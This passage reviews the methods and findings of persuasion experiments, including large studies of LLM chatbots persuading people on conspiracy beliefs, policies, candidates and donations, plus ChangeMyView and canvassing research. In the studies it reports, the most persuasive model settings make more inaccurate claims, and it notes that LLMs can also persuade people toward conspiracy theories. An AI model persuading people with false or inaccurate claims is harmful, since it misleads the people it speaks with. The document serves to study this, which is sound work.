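Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of declaring an effect when there is none, which means the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. They also want a good chance, usually 80 per cent, of detecting an effect that is really there. For this, the true effect δ has to lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 0.842 standard errors and solving for n gives

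n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.842)² / δ².

With a standard deviation of 30, detecting the chatbot's 3-point advantage over the leaflet would take n = 2 × 900 × 7.85 / 9, or about 1,570 people per group. Detecting its 8-point advantage over doing nothing would take only about 220 per group, so the choice of control group also affects the study's budget.

Asking people for their views before the message as well as after it reduces the number of participants needed, because much of the variation in the later answers comes from differences that already existed. If the first and second answers have a correlation of r, the first can predict a share r² of the variance in the second. With a correlation of 0.8, that share is 64 per cent, so a researcher who adjusts for the first answers needs only 36 per cent of the 1,570 people per group, or about 565. With a correlation of 0.7, she needs about 800.

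This adjustment works slightly better than subtracting each person's first answer from the second, because subtraction carries all the noise in the first answer into the change score. Subtraction multiplies the required number of people by 2(1 − r), which is 0.4 for a correlation of 0.8 and gives about 628 people. If the correlation is below 0.5, subtracting requires more people than ignoring the first answers.

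### Whether asking first changes the effect

The saving is worthwhile only if asking the first question doesn't much change the message's effect. For many years, most researchers who ran survey experiments asked only once, after the message, because they worried that people would stick to their first answers.

In *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) ran six studies to test whether measuring the outcome repeatedly changes the treatment effect. Designs with repeated measurements tended to find the same effects as designs that measured the outcome once, and their estimates were much more precise. Clifford et al. encouraged other researchers to adopt repeated measurements, and many did.

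The studies by Clifford and colleagues used students and online volunteers, and were too small to rule out a modest distortion. Jordan and colleagues ran a larger test in which 13,163 American adults each took part in six experiments. Two of the six, chosen at random for each person, used a single measurement, and the other four used repeated ones. Repeated measurement shrank the treatment effects by 20 per cent on average (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5 per cent). In the three experiments that compared separate groups of people, it also reduced the standard errors by 31 to 48 per cent. A correlation of 0.8 between a person's two answers would reduce them by 40 per cent.

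A 20 per cent loss would reduce the chatbot's effect from 3 points to 2.4. Detecting the smaller effect would take 565 / 0.8², or about 883 people per group, still far fewer than the 1,570 needed without asking first. With a loss of this size, asking first saves participants as long as the correlation is above 0.6. Jordan and colleagues therefore still recommend it for most purposes. But adding participants does not restore the missing fifth of the effect, so a health service that used the result to calculate the cost per persuaded parent would overestimate that cost.

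Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage, and may have increased it very slightly. Effects were 54 per cent smaller among people who could correctly say whether their view had changed since the first question, but barely differed among everyone else. This fits the idea that people who remember their first answer try to stick to it. However, Jordan and colleagues warn that the message affected who remembered correctly, so the comparison was no longer randomised.

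### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start. If some people leave after that, the ones who remain may no longer be comparable. Suppose that each group has 1,000 parents, half of whom rate the vaccine's safety at 30 and half at 70, and that the chatbot persuades nobody. A fifth of the sceptics find it irritating and close the window. The 900 parents who remain have an average of

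(400 × 30 + 500 × 70) / 900 = 52.2.

If nobody leaves the control group, its average is still 50, so the chatbot appears to have raised belief by 2.2 points when it only drove away people who disagreed with it. Even with equal dropout in both groups, the comparison could be unfair, because the parents who drop out after a dull leaflet might differ from those who drop out after the chatbot.

The researcher can work out how wrong the result could be by filling in the missing answers with the most extreme values. If all 100 missing parents had answered 0, the chatbot group's average would be 47, and if they had all answered 100, it would be 57. So even though only a tenth of the group left, the true effect could be anywhere between −3 and +7 points.

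First answers would help here too, by showing that the missing parents were sceptics. Adjusting for those answers would remove the false effect in this example. It would not help if the sceptics who left were the ones the arguments would have affected least, because they had given the same first answer as the sceptics who stayed.

Excluding participants who didn't read the message properly can make the treatment and control groups less comparable. Those participants may differ from the rest, and researchers can't identify their counterparts in a control group that had nothing to read. Keeping everyone in their assigned group is safer, but the estimate then includes people who didn't read the message. If a message moves its readers by 5 points and only 60 per cent of the group read it, the average effect is 3 points. Mummolo and Peterson think that many survey experiments measure an effect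 diluted in this way.

Asking people a question before they see the message can make some of them drop out. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the promised gains in precision depend on keeping the sample the same size. Losing people before random assignment doesn't bias the comparison, but the result no longer covers those who left. On the chatbot figures, asking first would still be worthwhile if up to 44 per cent of participants left at that stage, even with the 20 per cent reduction in the effect.

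### People who answer surveys for a living

Most of these experiments recruit from panels whose members answer surveys for small payments. Random assignment gives a fair estimate of the effect on those members. Applying that estimate to hesitant parents in general assumes that other parents would respond the same way, but people who dislike chatbots may never sign up to talk to one.

Jordan and colleagues ran their experiments on two paid panels that anyone can join, Prolific and Lucid, and on AmeriSpeak, whose operator recruits members at random. The typical AmeriSpeak member had taken two surveys in the past month, while the typical Prolific member had taken 30 or more. People also answered less carefully on Lucid, where the researchers excluded 681 participants for failing at least two of six quality checks, compared with 38 on Prolific.

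Despite this, all six effects went in the same direction in all three samples, though their sizes varied. One experiment asked people whether they would support a new clinic for opioid addiction either two miles or a quarter of a mile from their home. When the researchers asked only once, the greater distance raised support by 11 points on AmeriSpeak, 7 on Prolific and 5 on Lucid. Some of that variation is chance, but a paid panel seems more reliable for finding out whether a message works than for measuring how large its effect is.

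Experience with surveys may also weaken treatment effects. Mummolo and Peterson cite earlier work that found smaller effects among people who had taken part in many experiments. Jordan and colleagues note that some participants now use AI tools to get through surveys faster. In a study of AI persuasion, this means that some replies to the chatbot might be written by another AI instead of the participant.

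### Who was persuaded

Even a perfect experiment gives only the average effect of a message, not the number of people it moved. Suppose that 40 per cent of the control group support a policy, compared with 50 per cent of the people who received a message in favour of it. The message must have won over at least 10 per cent of people, and more than that if it also put some people off.

Everyone belongs to one of four types. Let P be the percentage who would support the policy only with the message, and D the percentage who would support it only without. Let A be the percentage who would support it either way, and N the percentage who would never support it. The supporters in the message group are P and A, and those in the control group are D and A, so

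P + A = 50 and D + A = 40.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives P − D = 10. Since D cannot be negative, P is at least 10. Since A cannot be negative either, the first equation means that P is at most 50. Every value in between fits the results equally well:

| | Message puts nobody off | In between | Message moves as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: support only with the message | 10 | 30 | 50 |
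| D: support only without the message | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| A: support either way | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| N: support neither way | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Support in the control group (D + A) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Support in the message group (P + A) | 50 | 50 | 50 |

More participants would not narrow this range, because it doesn't come from chance. In general, if t per cent of the message group and c per cent of the control group support the policy, P lies between t − c (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of t and 100 − c. P cannot exceed 100 − c because the message can win over only people who would not have supported the policy without the message.

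If we assume that the message put nobody off, P is exactly 10. This assumption may be reasonable for a factual leaflet, but less so for a pushy canvasser.

People's answers before the message can narrow the range without that assumption. Suppose that 40 people in every 100 supported the policy at the start, and that the number of them who still support it later is 38 without the message and 38 with it. Of the other 60, 2 support it later without the message and 12 with it. Total support is again 40 without the message and 50 with it. Among the original supporters, the message won over at most 2, because only 2 would have dropped their support without it. Among the other 60, it won over at least 10 (12 − 2) and at most 12. P therefore lies between 10 and 14 per cent instead of between 10 and 50.

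Asking people whether they changed their minds is a poor substitute for these calculations. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments comparing separate groups, half of the participants whose answers had changed said their view had stayed about the same, and another 11 per cent said it had moved in the opposite direction.

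## What experiments with recruited participants have found

Until recently, researchers studying persuasion by conversation had to hire and train human persuaders, who are expensive and inconsistent. An LLM can hold thousands of conversations under the same instructions, and researchers get a transcript of each. Most of the largest experiments since 2024 have therefore used LLMs to try to persuade participants who agreed to take part for a small payment.

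### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) made this method widely known. Many psychologists had argued that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as certainty or feeling unique, and that facts would therefore hardly move them. Costello and colleagues suspected that the facts in earlier experiments had been too general. Two people who think the moon landings were faked may rely on different evidence, and a standard leaflet may not address either person's evidence.

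In one experiment, researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers dropped people who rated their own statement below 50. They randomly assigned 60 per cent of the rest to a three-round conversation in which the model saw their evidence and rating and tried to talk them out of the theory. The other 40 per cent chatted with it about a neutral topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

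In the first study, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points compared with the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Afterwards, 27.4 per cent of the people who had discussed their theory rated it below 50, against 2.4 per cent of the control group. A second study, which asked for the theory in slightly different words, found an effect of 12.3 points. Because the studies kept only people who started above 50, belief could have fallen through regression to the mean. It fell by 1 per cent in the first control group and 3 per cent in the second, compared with 21 and 19 per cent among people who had argued with the chatbot. Belief fell less among people who called the theory central to their view of the world, but still fell by about 6 points among the most attached.

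*Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the screening rules in the paper didn't match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues deposited corrected data, with samples of 748 and 1,346 people. Their summary still gives a reduction in belief of about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Those experiments are better evidence for the effect than any reanalysis of the original data. The figures of 16.8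 and 12.3 come from the version before the correction.

A chatbot might do well against old conspiracy theories only because its training text contains many rebuttals of them. Costello's co-author David Rand and others tested the method on recent events, as New Atlas describes in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*. Soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, they recruited a total of 1,514 Americans who held conspiratorial beliefs about one of these events. The chatbot could still counter these beliefs, even though investigators knew little about the events at that point. LLMs can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, so the effect doesn't depend on arguing for the truth.

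### Facts, and how many of them are true

Costello and colleagues used one model with one set of instructions, so they could not say which features of a chatbot make it persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues varied many of these features across three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 LLMs and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position on a percentage scale, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated the position again. These experiments therefore measured an attitude, whereas Costello and colleagues measured a belief.

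A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. The next-best technique beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points. Some techniques, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own moral values), did worse than the plain instruction.

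Conversations also persuaded people more than written messages did. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written, and the newer GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Some of that difference may arise because a nine-minute chat takes longer than reading the message and contains far more material.

Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training associated with an extra 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. The researchers also built a scoring model from 56,283 of their own conversations. It chose among at least twelve replies at each turn, picking the one most likely to persuade. This raised a small open-source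 model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

The researchers checked 466,769 claims from the conversations and rated 81 per cent as accurate. An LLM did most of the checking, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (r = 0.84). But the most persuasive settings were also the least accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures in one of the experiments were 56 and 70 per cent.

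This doesn't show that the false claims persuaded people. A model trying to produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether false claims add to persuasion by telling one model to make things up, which did not make it more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this result is weaker evidence than it sounds. They also found that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive.

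### Voters in three elections

Attitudes to candidates may be harder to change than attitudes to policies, since people have usually already heard a lot about the candidates. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. They randomly assigned voters to talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

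In the American experiment, with about 2,300 people, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. An AI arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the AI's candidate shifted by about 10 points. Lin and colleagues describe the effects as larger than those typically found for video advertisements.

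The study began in the United States. A referee's summary in the *Peer Review File* (2025) mentions only the presidential election and a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics, which suggests that the researchers added Canada and Poland during revision. The larger effects in those two countries therefore came from repeating the design, which makes it less likely that the American result was a fluke. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard most of the arguments during the 2024 campaign, but the experiment did not test that.

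Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), point out that the models spread more inaccuracies for some candidates than for others, even when explicitly told to be truthful. Nature Asia also notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how far the effects would carry over to a real campaign.

### AI against expert human persuaders

None of these studies shows whether a person could have done as well as the AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was practically zero (0.02 standard deviations), but the results varied widely between studies.

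An average like this depends on which humans and which models the studies used. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger human persuaders. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. The control group talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

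The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of a survey panel to debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. All but the ordinary panel members competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect in points (95% interval) |
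|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 panel members | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) |
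| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) |

The AI systems averaged about 13 points, 8.2 more than the ordinary panel members and 4.6 more than the uncoached debaters. During coaching, the debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They improved by 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

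The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI sent 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). This is the most informative result in the study because it comes from random assignment and links the advantage to how much the AI can write. The researchers limited length and speed together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. The chat program may also have held the humans back. They could not type while waiting for a reply or paste in text, so a debater with eight hours of research had to write every message from scratch instead of pasting in prepared answers, as she could have done outside the study.

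Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words matter because they carry extra claims. The limits reduced the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75 per cent. Participants also seemed unable to tell false claims from accurate ones, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with their feeling that the partner had lied. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, though, and persuaders who make more of them may differ in other ways. It is also unclear whether each claim adds a little to the effect or a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that suits the listener.

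The importance of volume may help explain why the meta-analysis found no difference. When the human and the AI in an experiment each supply one text of the same length, neither has the advantage in volume that this study identifies.

### Tailored messages

Many people worry that an AI could use personal data to find the argument that works on a particular person. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much more persuasive this would make the AI.

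In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. Some of these opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of increasing the participant's agreement were 81 per cent higher than a human opponent's (95 per cent interval 26 to 161 per cent). If a human opponent would succeed with 30 people in 100, for example, GPT-4 would succeed with about 44. Without the information, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and not distinguishable from zero. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. Messages that ChatGPT had matched to a person's psychological profile influenced people more than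 messages it had not matched.

In much larger experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation added only 0.43 points to the persuasive effect (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.64). The simplest of their three methods gave the model the participant's initial rating and the reasons behind it. The other two used those answers, together with nine facts about the person's background and politics, either to train the model or to select its replies. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Two American studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

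Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement. With the figures from the earlier chatbot example, a standard deviation of 30 and a correlation of 0.8 between first and second answers, detecting an effect of 0.43 points would take about 27,500 people per group. With 450 per group, an estimate has to reach about 2.4 points to be statistically significant, more than five times the effect the large study found. Most small studies of a small effect will therefore find no significant effect, and those that do find one will overestimate its size.

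The 81 per cent figure in the GPT-4 debates comes from comparing a personalised AI with a human. Measuring what the personal data added requires comparing the AI that had the data with the AI that didn't. Only the personalised AI beat humans by a statistically significant margin, but that doesn't show the data helped, because one result can be significant and another not even when they differ very little.

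The studies may also mean different things by personalisation. In a conversation, a model given no information about a person in advance can still respond to what she writes. If the hesitant parent mentions a news story about side effects, the model can address that story without being told her age or how she votes. The 0.43 points measure what advance information adds to a conversation that already adapts in this way. A fixed message cannot adapt, so advance information has more room to help. Costello and colleagues gave every participant in the treatment group a tailored conversation, so their study cannot show how much the tailoring contributed. On present evidence, advance information adds little to a political conversation of several turns, and the evidence for tailoring single messages comes from smaller studies.

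### Knowing that the persuader is an AI

Costello and colleagues told their participants that they were talking to an AI, while Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell their 2026 participants. This difference could affect the results. The marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino has found that people argue back less when they think they face an AI. Someone who raises fewer objections is easier to persuade, so part of a chatbot's effect could come from what people believe about chatbots.

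When talking to an AI weakens people's belief in conspiracy theories, the main reason doesn't seem to be that they know it is an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes a preregistered experiment with 955 people, in which the conversations still reduced belief when participants thought the AI was a human. Hackenburg and colleagues also found an advantage for AI among people who had not been told what they were talking to, and they cite work in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

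In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried over three rounds to persuade people of the consensus view among economists on a question they had got wrong. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Costello and colleagues similarly found larger effects among people who trusted AI more. Results may therefore differ from year to year if public trust in these systems changes.

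### What is left after a month or more

In most of these experiments, participants gave their second answer within minutes. Several research teams questioned their participants again later and got quite different results.

| What people rated | Time since the conversation | What remained of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in their own conspiracy theory (first study, 2024) | 2 months | No detectable loss |
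| Policy position, after talking to GPT-4o (2025) | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent |
| Candidates and voting intentions (2025) | More than 1 month | About a third |
| Policy position, after talking to an AI (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 14 per cent |
| Policy position, after talking to a human (2026) | 5 to 10 months | 5 per cent, not distinguishable from zero |

The figure for voters comes from a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, and the others from the papers themselves.

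In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead shrank from more than 5 points to 1.5. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the earlier figures using only the conversations that people re-rated later, so a change in who was answering cannot explain the fall.

Taken together, the results for policy positions don't fit the simplest curve, in which an effect shrinks by the same proportion every month. If an effect of 12.9 points shrank to 40 per cent of its size every month, only about 1 per cent of it, or 0.13 points, would be left after five months. The 2026 study found an effect of 1.9 points after a typical gap of ten months. Perhaps most of an effect disappears quickly and a small part lasts. Or the effects of the 2026 conversations, which used newer models and covered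 only ten issues, may have been more durable from the start. Researchers would have to question the same people on several dates to decide between these explanations.

Another problem is that some participants don't return for the follow-up. Of the 4,055 participants in the first three experiments of 2026, 2,782 (69 per cent) answered again. If the conversation had no lasting effect on the rest, the average over everyone would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. People from the AI and human groups returned at similar rates, and the AI remained more persuasive in several checks for uneven dropout, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the estimated size of either effect. In the first conspiracy study, 14 per cent of participants did not complete the follow-up. Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, and still found an effect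 of 12.7 points.

It isn't clear why the effect didn't fade in the conspiracy study when it faded so much in the political studies. Participants in the conspiracy study discussed a factual claim, and someone who learns that their main piece of evidence is wrong may have no reason to rely on it again. On political issues, people hear new arguments from both sides in the news every week. Participants in the conspiracy study could also have remembered how they rated their theory after the conversation and repeated that rating. The effects of the chatbots in the HPV trial and the fact-checks on COVID-19 vaccines faded within weeks, as in the political studies.

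Follow-up surveys also help test whether participants are just saying what they think the researcher wants. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness or inattention can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That seems right for the 1.9 points that lasted. The other 11 points could have been real changes of mind that wore off, the effect of having just thought about the arguments, or courtesy towards a partner who had made an effort. A later survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because the effect would be gone in each case.

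### From a rating to a vote or a donation

The 3.9-point shift towards Harris measures movement along a scale, not the percentage of Trump's supporters who would have voted for her. Someone who moves from 20 to 24 still prefers Trump. Lin and colleagues also analysed how likely people said they were to vote and whom they said they would choose. These answers are closer to the election, but they are still predictions, and people overestimate how likely they are to vote. Because the ballot is secret, American records show whether a person voted but not for whom, so researchers can check at most the prediction about turnout. If a third of the shift remained after a month, a conversation held a month before polling day would leave a shift of 1.3 points when people voted.

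Effects on attitudes are also a poor guide to effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite their own earlier work, in which the two were sometimes uncorrelated and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. They therefore ran a fourth experiment, in which participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI, a professional canvasser or, in the control group, an AI about another subject. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves.

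The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain (95 per cent interval 11.3 to 18.1). Most of the difference came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

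Giving away part of an unexpected £1 bonus is real behaviour, but it costs the giver very little. Canvassers also normally work face to face and ask for regular payments. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

### What other researchers can reuse

All these results are averages, so modelling how individuals respond requires the underlying records. Costello and colleagues have published each participant's data, including ratings from before and after the conversation and from the follow-ups. The corrected files omit everything participants wrote, to protect their privacy, although the original release came with a website for browsing the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues put the code and replication materials for the 2025 study online.

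For the 2026 study, the researchers released the ratings and measures computed from the conversations, such as the number of claims, but only 24 example transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that funded the work, doesn't allow its researchers to share the rest. The transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with how far each person's views moved to train a more persuasive AI, as the researchers did in 2025 with their scoring model.

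Even with the complete transcripts, a reader could not tell from the ratings which claims changed a participant's mind. In the conspiracy study and both sets of policy experiments, participants gave only two ratings, one before the conversation and one after it, so a transcript with 37 claims has a single change score.

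## Evidence from forums, platforms and election campaigns

Users of Change My View, a section of the discussion site Reddit, say publicly which arguments changed their minds. They post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) reports that the forum opened in January 2013 and had more than three million users by March 2023. Posters must give their reasons in at least 500 characters and stay to answer replies. If a reply changes a poster's view, the poster responds with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard of the people who have earned the most.

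People on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum argue about subjects they chose themselves, and no researcher recruits or pays them. They award a delta to a specific reply that changed their view, whereas ratings before and after a long conversation don't show which part of it had an effect. But nobody assigns the replies at random, so a feature common in replies that earn deltas may not be what changed people's views.

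### Which replies earn a delta

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) collected 20,626 discussions from the forum's first two and a half years, with about 1.26 million posts and replies. They looked most closely at discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and one from the original poster. In 70 per cent of these, nobody earned a delta, even though the original posters had asked people to argue with them.

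In discussions that attracted at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. Early replies also did better among people who had never posted on the forum before, so the pattern isn't just due to experienced debaters replying first. However, the tenth reply might have worked just as well if it had come first, because the first challenger can use the most obvious good argument, and an author who has already changed her mind has less left to concede.

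None of the 129 exchanges in which a challenger replied to the author six or more times ended in a delta. An author convinced by the second reply has little reason to continue, so the long exchanges are mostly those in which the early replies had already failed. Their lack of deltas is therefore weak evidence that persistence backfires. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the researchers decided who got a conversation and who got a single message, the conversations persuaded people more.

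To study wording, Tan and colleagues paired replies that used similar vocabulary and responded to the same post, but only one of which had earned a delta. A statistical model that compared each reply's words with those of the post picked the successful reply 65.1 per cent of the time, against 59.6 per cent for a simpler baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. The best single predictor of success was sharing fewer words with the post. Successful replies also tended to be longer and calmer, and to contain more links.

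Predicting who would change their mind was much harder. Using only the text of the post, the best model scored 0.54 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, and human judges did no better than guessing. This is discouraging for modelling individual responses, since each author had written at least a paragraph explaining why they held the view. Authors who wrote "I" were somewhat more open to persuasion than those who wrote "we".

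Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, reused 3,051 posts and 293,297 comments from the same corpus, so the discussions are more than ten years old. They had an LLM label replies by which of ten strategies they used, and tested which strategies were associated with deltas. The table shows the five strategies with a statistically significant association. A positive coefficient means that replies using the strategy were more likely to earn a delta.

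| Strategy in the reply | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession establishes common ground, which makes the author readier to accept the evidence that follows. That is plausible, but the size of the disagreement could also explain the result. Someone who concedes a point may have mostly agreed with the author from the start, and small disagreements are easier to settle. The negative result for logic and evidence seems to conflict with the British experiments, in which telling a chatbot to use facts was the most effective instruction. The British result deserves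 more weight because it came from random assignment. Freeborn and colleagues also warn that their label for logic may include replies that mention evidence without using it well. Tan and colleagues found more links in successful replies, which also makes it seem unlikely that evidence puts these authors off.

### What a delta leaves out

A delta doesn't record how far someone moved. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish between abandoning a view, revising it, and admitting that the other side has a good point. If the hesitant parent posted that the HPV vaccine is unsafe, she could award a delta to a reply that raised her belief in its safety from 10 to 90, or to one that only convinced her that fainting is a rare side effect.

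Counting deltas also misses people who change their minds silently, so a reply without a delta has not necessarily failed. *Changing Views* (2019) points out that researchers cannot tell which chain of arguments persuaded someone unless that person says so. Someone who posts a view may change their mind a week later, or may not want to concede to a rude stranger. Many others read without writing anything, and they may include most of the people a good reply persuades.

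The people who post on the forum are unusual. The forum asks them to accept that they may be wrong, which excludes the people campaigners and health services find hardest to reach. Freeborn and colleagues add that the posts under-represent polarising political topics and subjects from outside the West.

The archive also lacks a control group. People often post because they already have doubts, and some would have changed their view without any replies, but the archive doesn't show how many. Comparing two replies to the same post doesn't solve this, because it shows which reply the author credited, not what the author would have thought without either. Researchers could estimate how many would have changed their view anyway by asking authors to rate their belief when they submit a post, delaying publication for a random half, and asking everyone again a day later.

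### Votes and conversations at the door

Field experiments randomly assign households to receive a visit, a call or a leaflet, so they have the control group that a forum lacks. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments on how American campaigns affect people's choice of candidate and found an average effect of zero in general elections. They then added nine experiments of their own, carried out by Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to the trade unions. These increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and their average effect was also zero.

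Yet a year earlier, in *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) had found a large and lasting effect from conversations of about ten minutes. The study took place in Miami, where the county had just banned discrimination against transgender people. Canvassers asked voters to describe a time when someone had judged them for being different, and then to consider how that experience resembled a transgender person's. The method came from the Los Angeles organisation whose canvassing LaCour had claimed to study.

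The researchers invited 68,378 registered voters to take what looked like an unrelated online survey, and 1,825 did. They randomly assigned these people's households to a canvasser's visit about either transgender people or recycling. Only 501 people came to the door, but because canvassers knocked in both groups, the researchers could compare just those who answered, so the low response did not dilute the result. In the follow-up surveys, the researchers hid a few relevant questions among dozens of others, which made it harder for people to guess what answer anyone wanted.

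The conversations made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0-to-100 feeling thermometer. By comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treatment group was still more accepting after three months, when 385 of the 501 participants answered the survey.

The evidence on support for the anti-discrimination law is weaker. The groups didn't differ after three days or three weeks. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", registered that explanation in advance, and added a definition to the question at six weeks. Support was then 0.36 points higher in the visited group, on a scale from −3 to +3. Everyone then watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but a gap of 0.40 points remained. At three months the gap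 was 0.30. This gap and the one after the advertisement were statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in a single direction.

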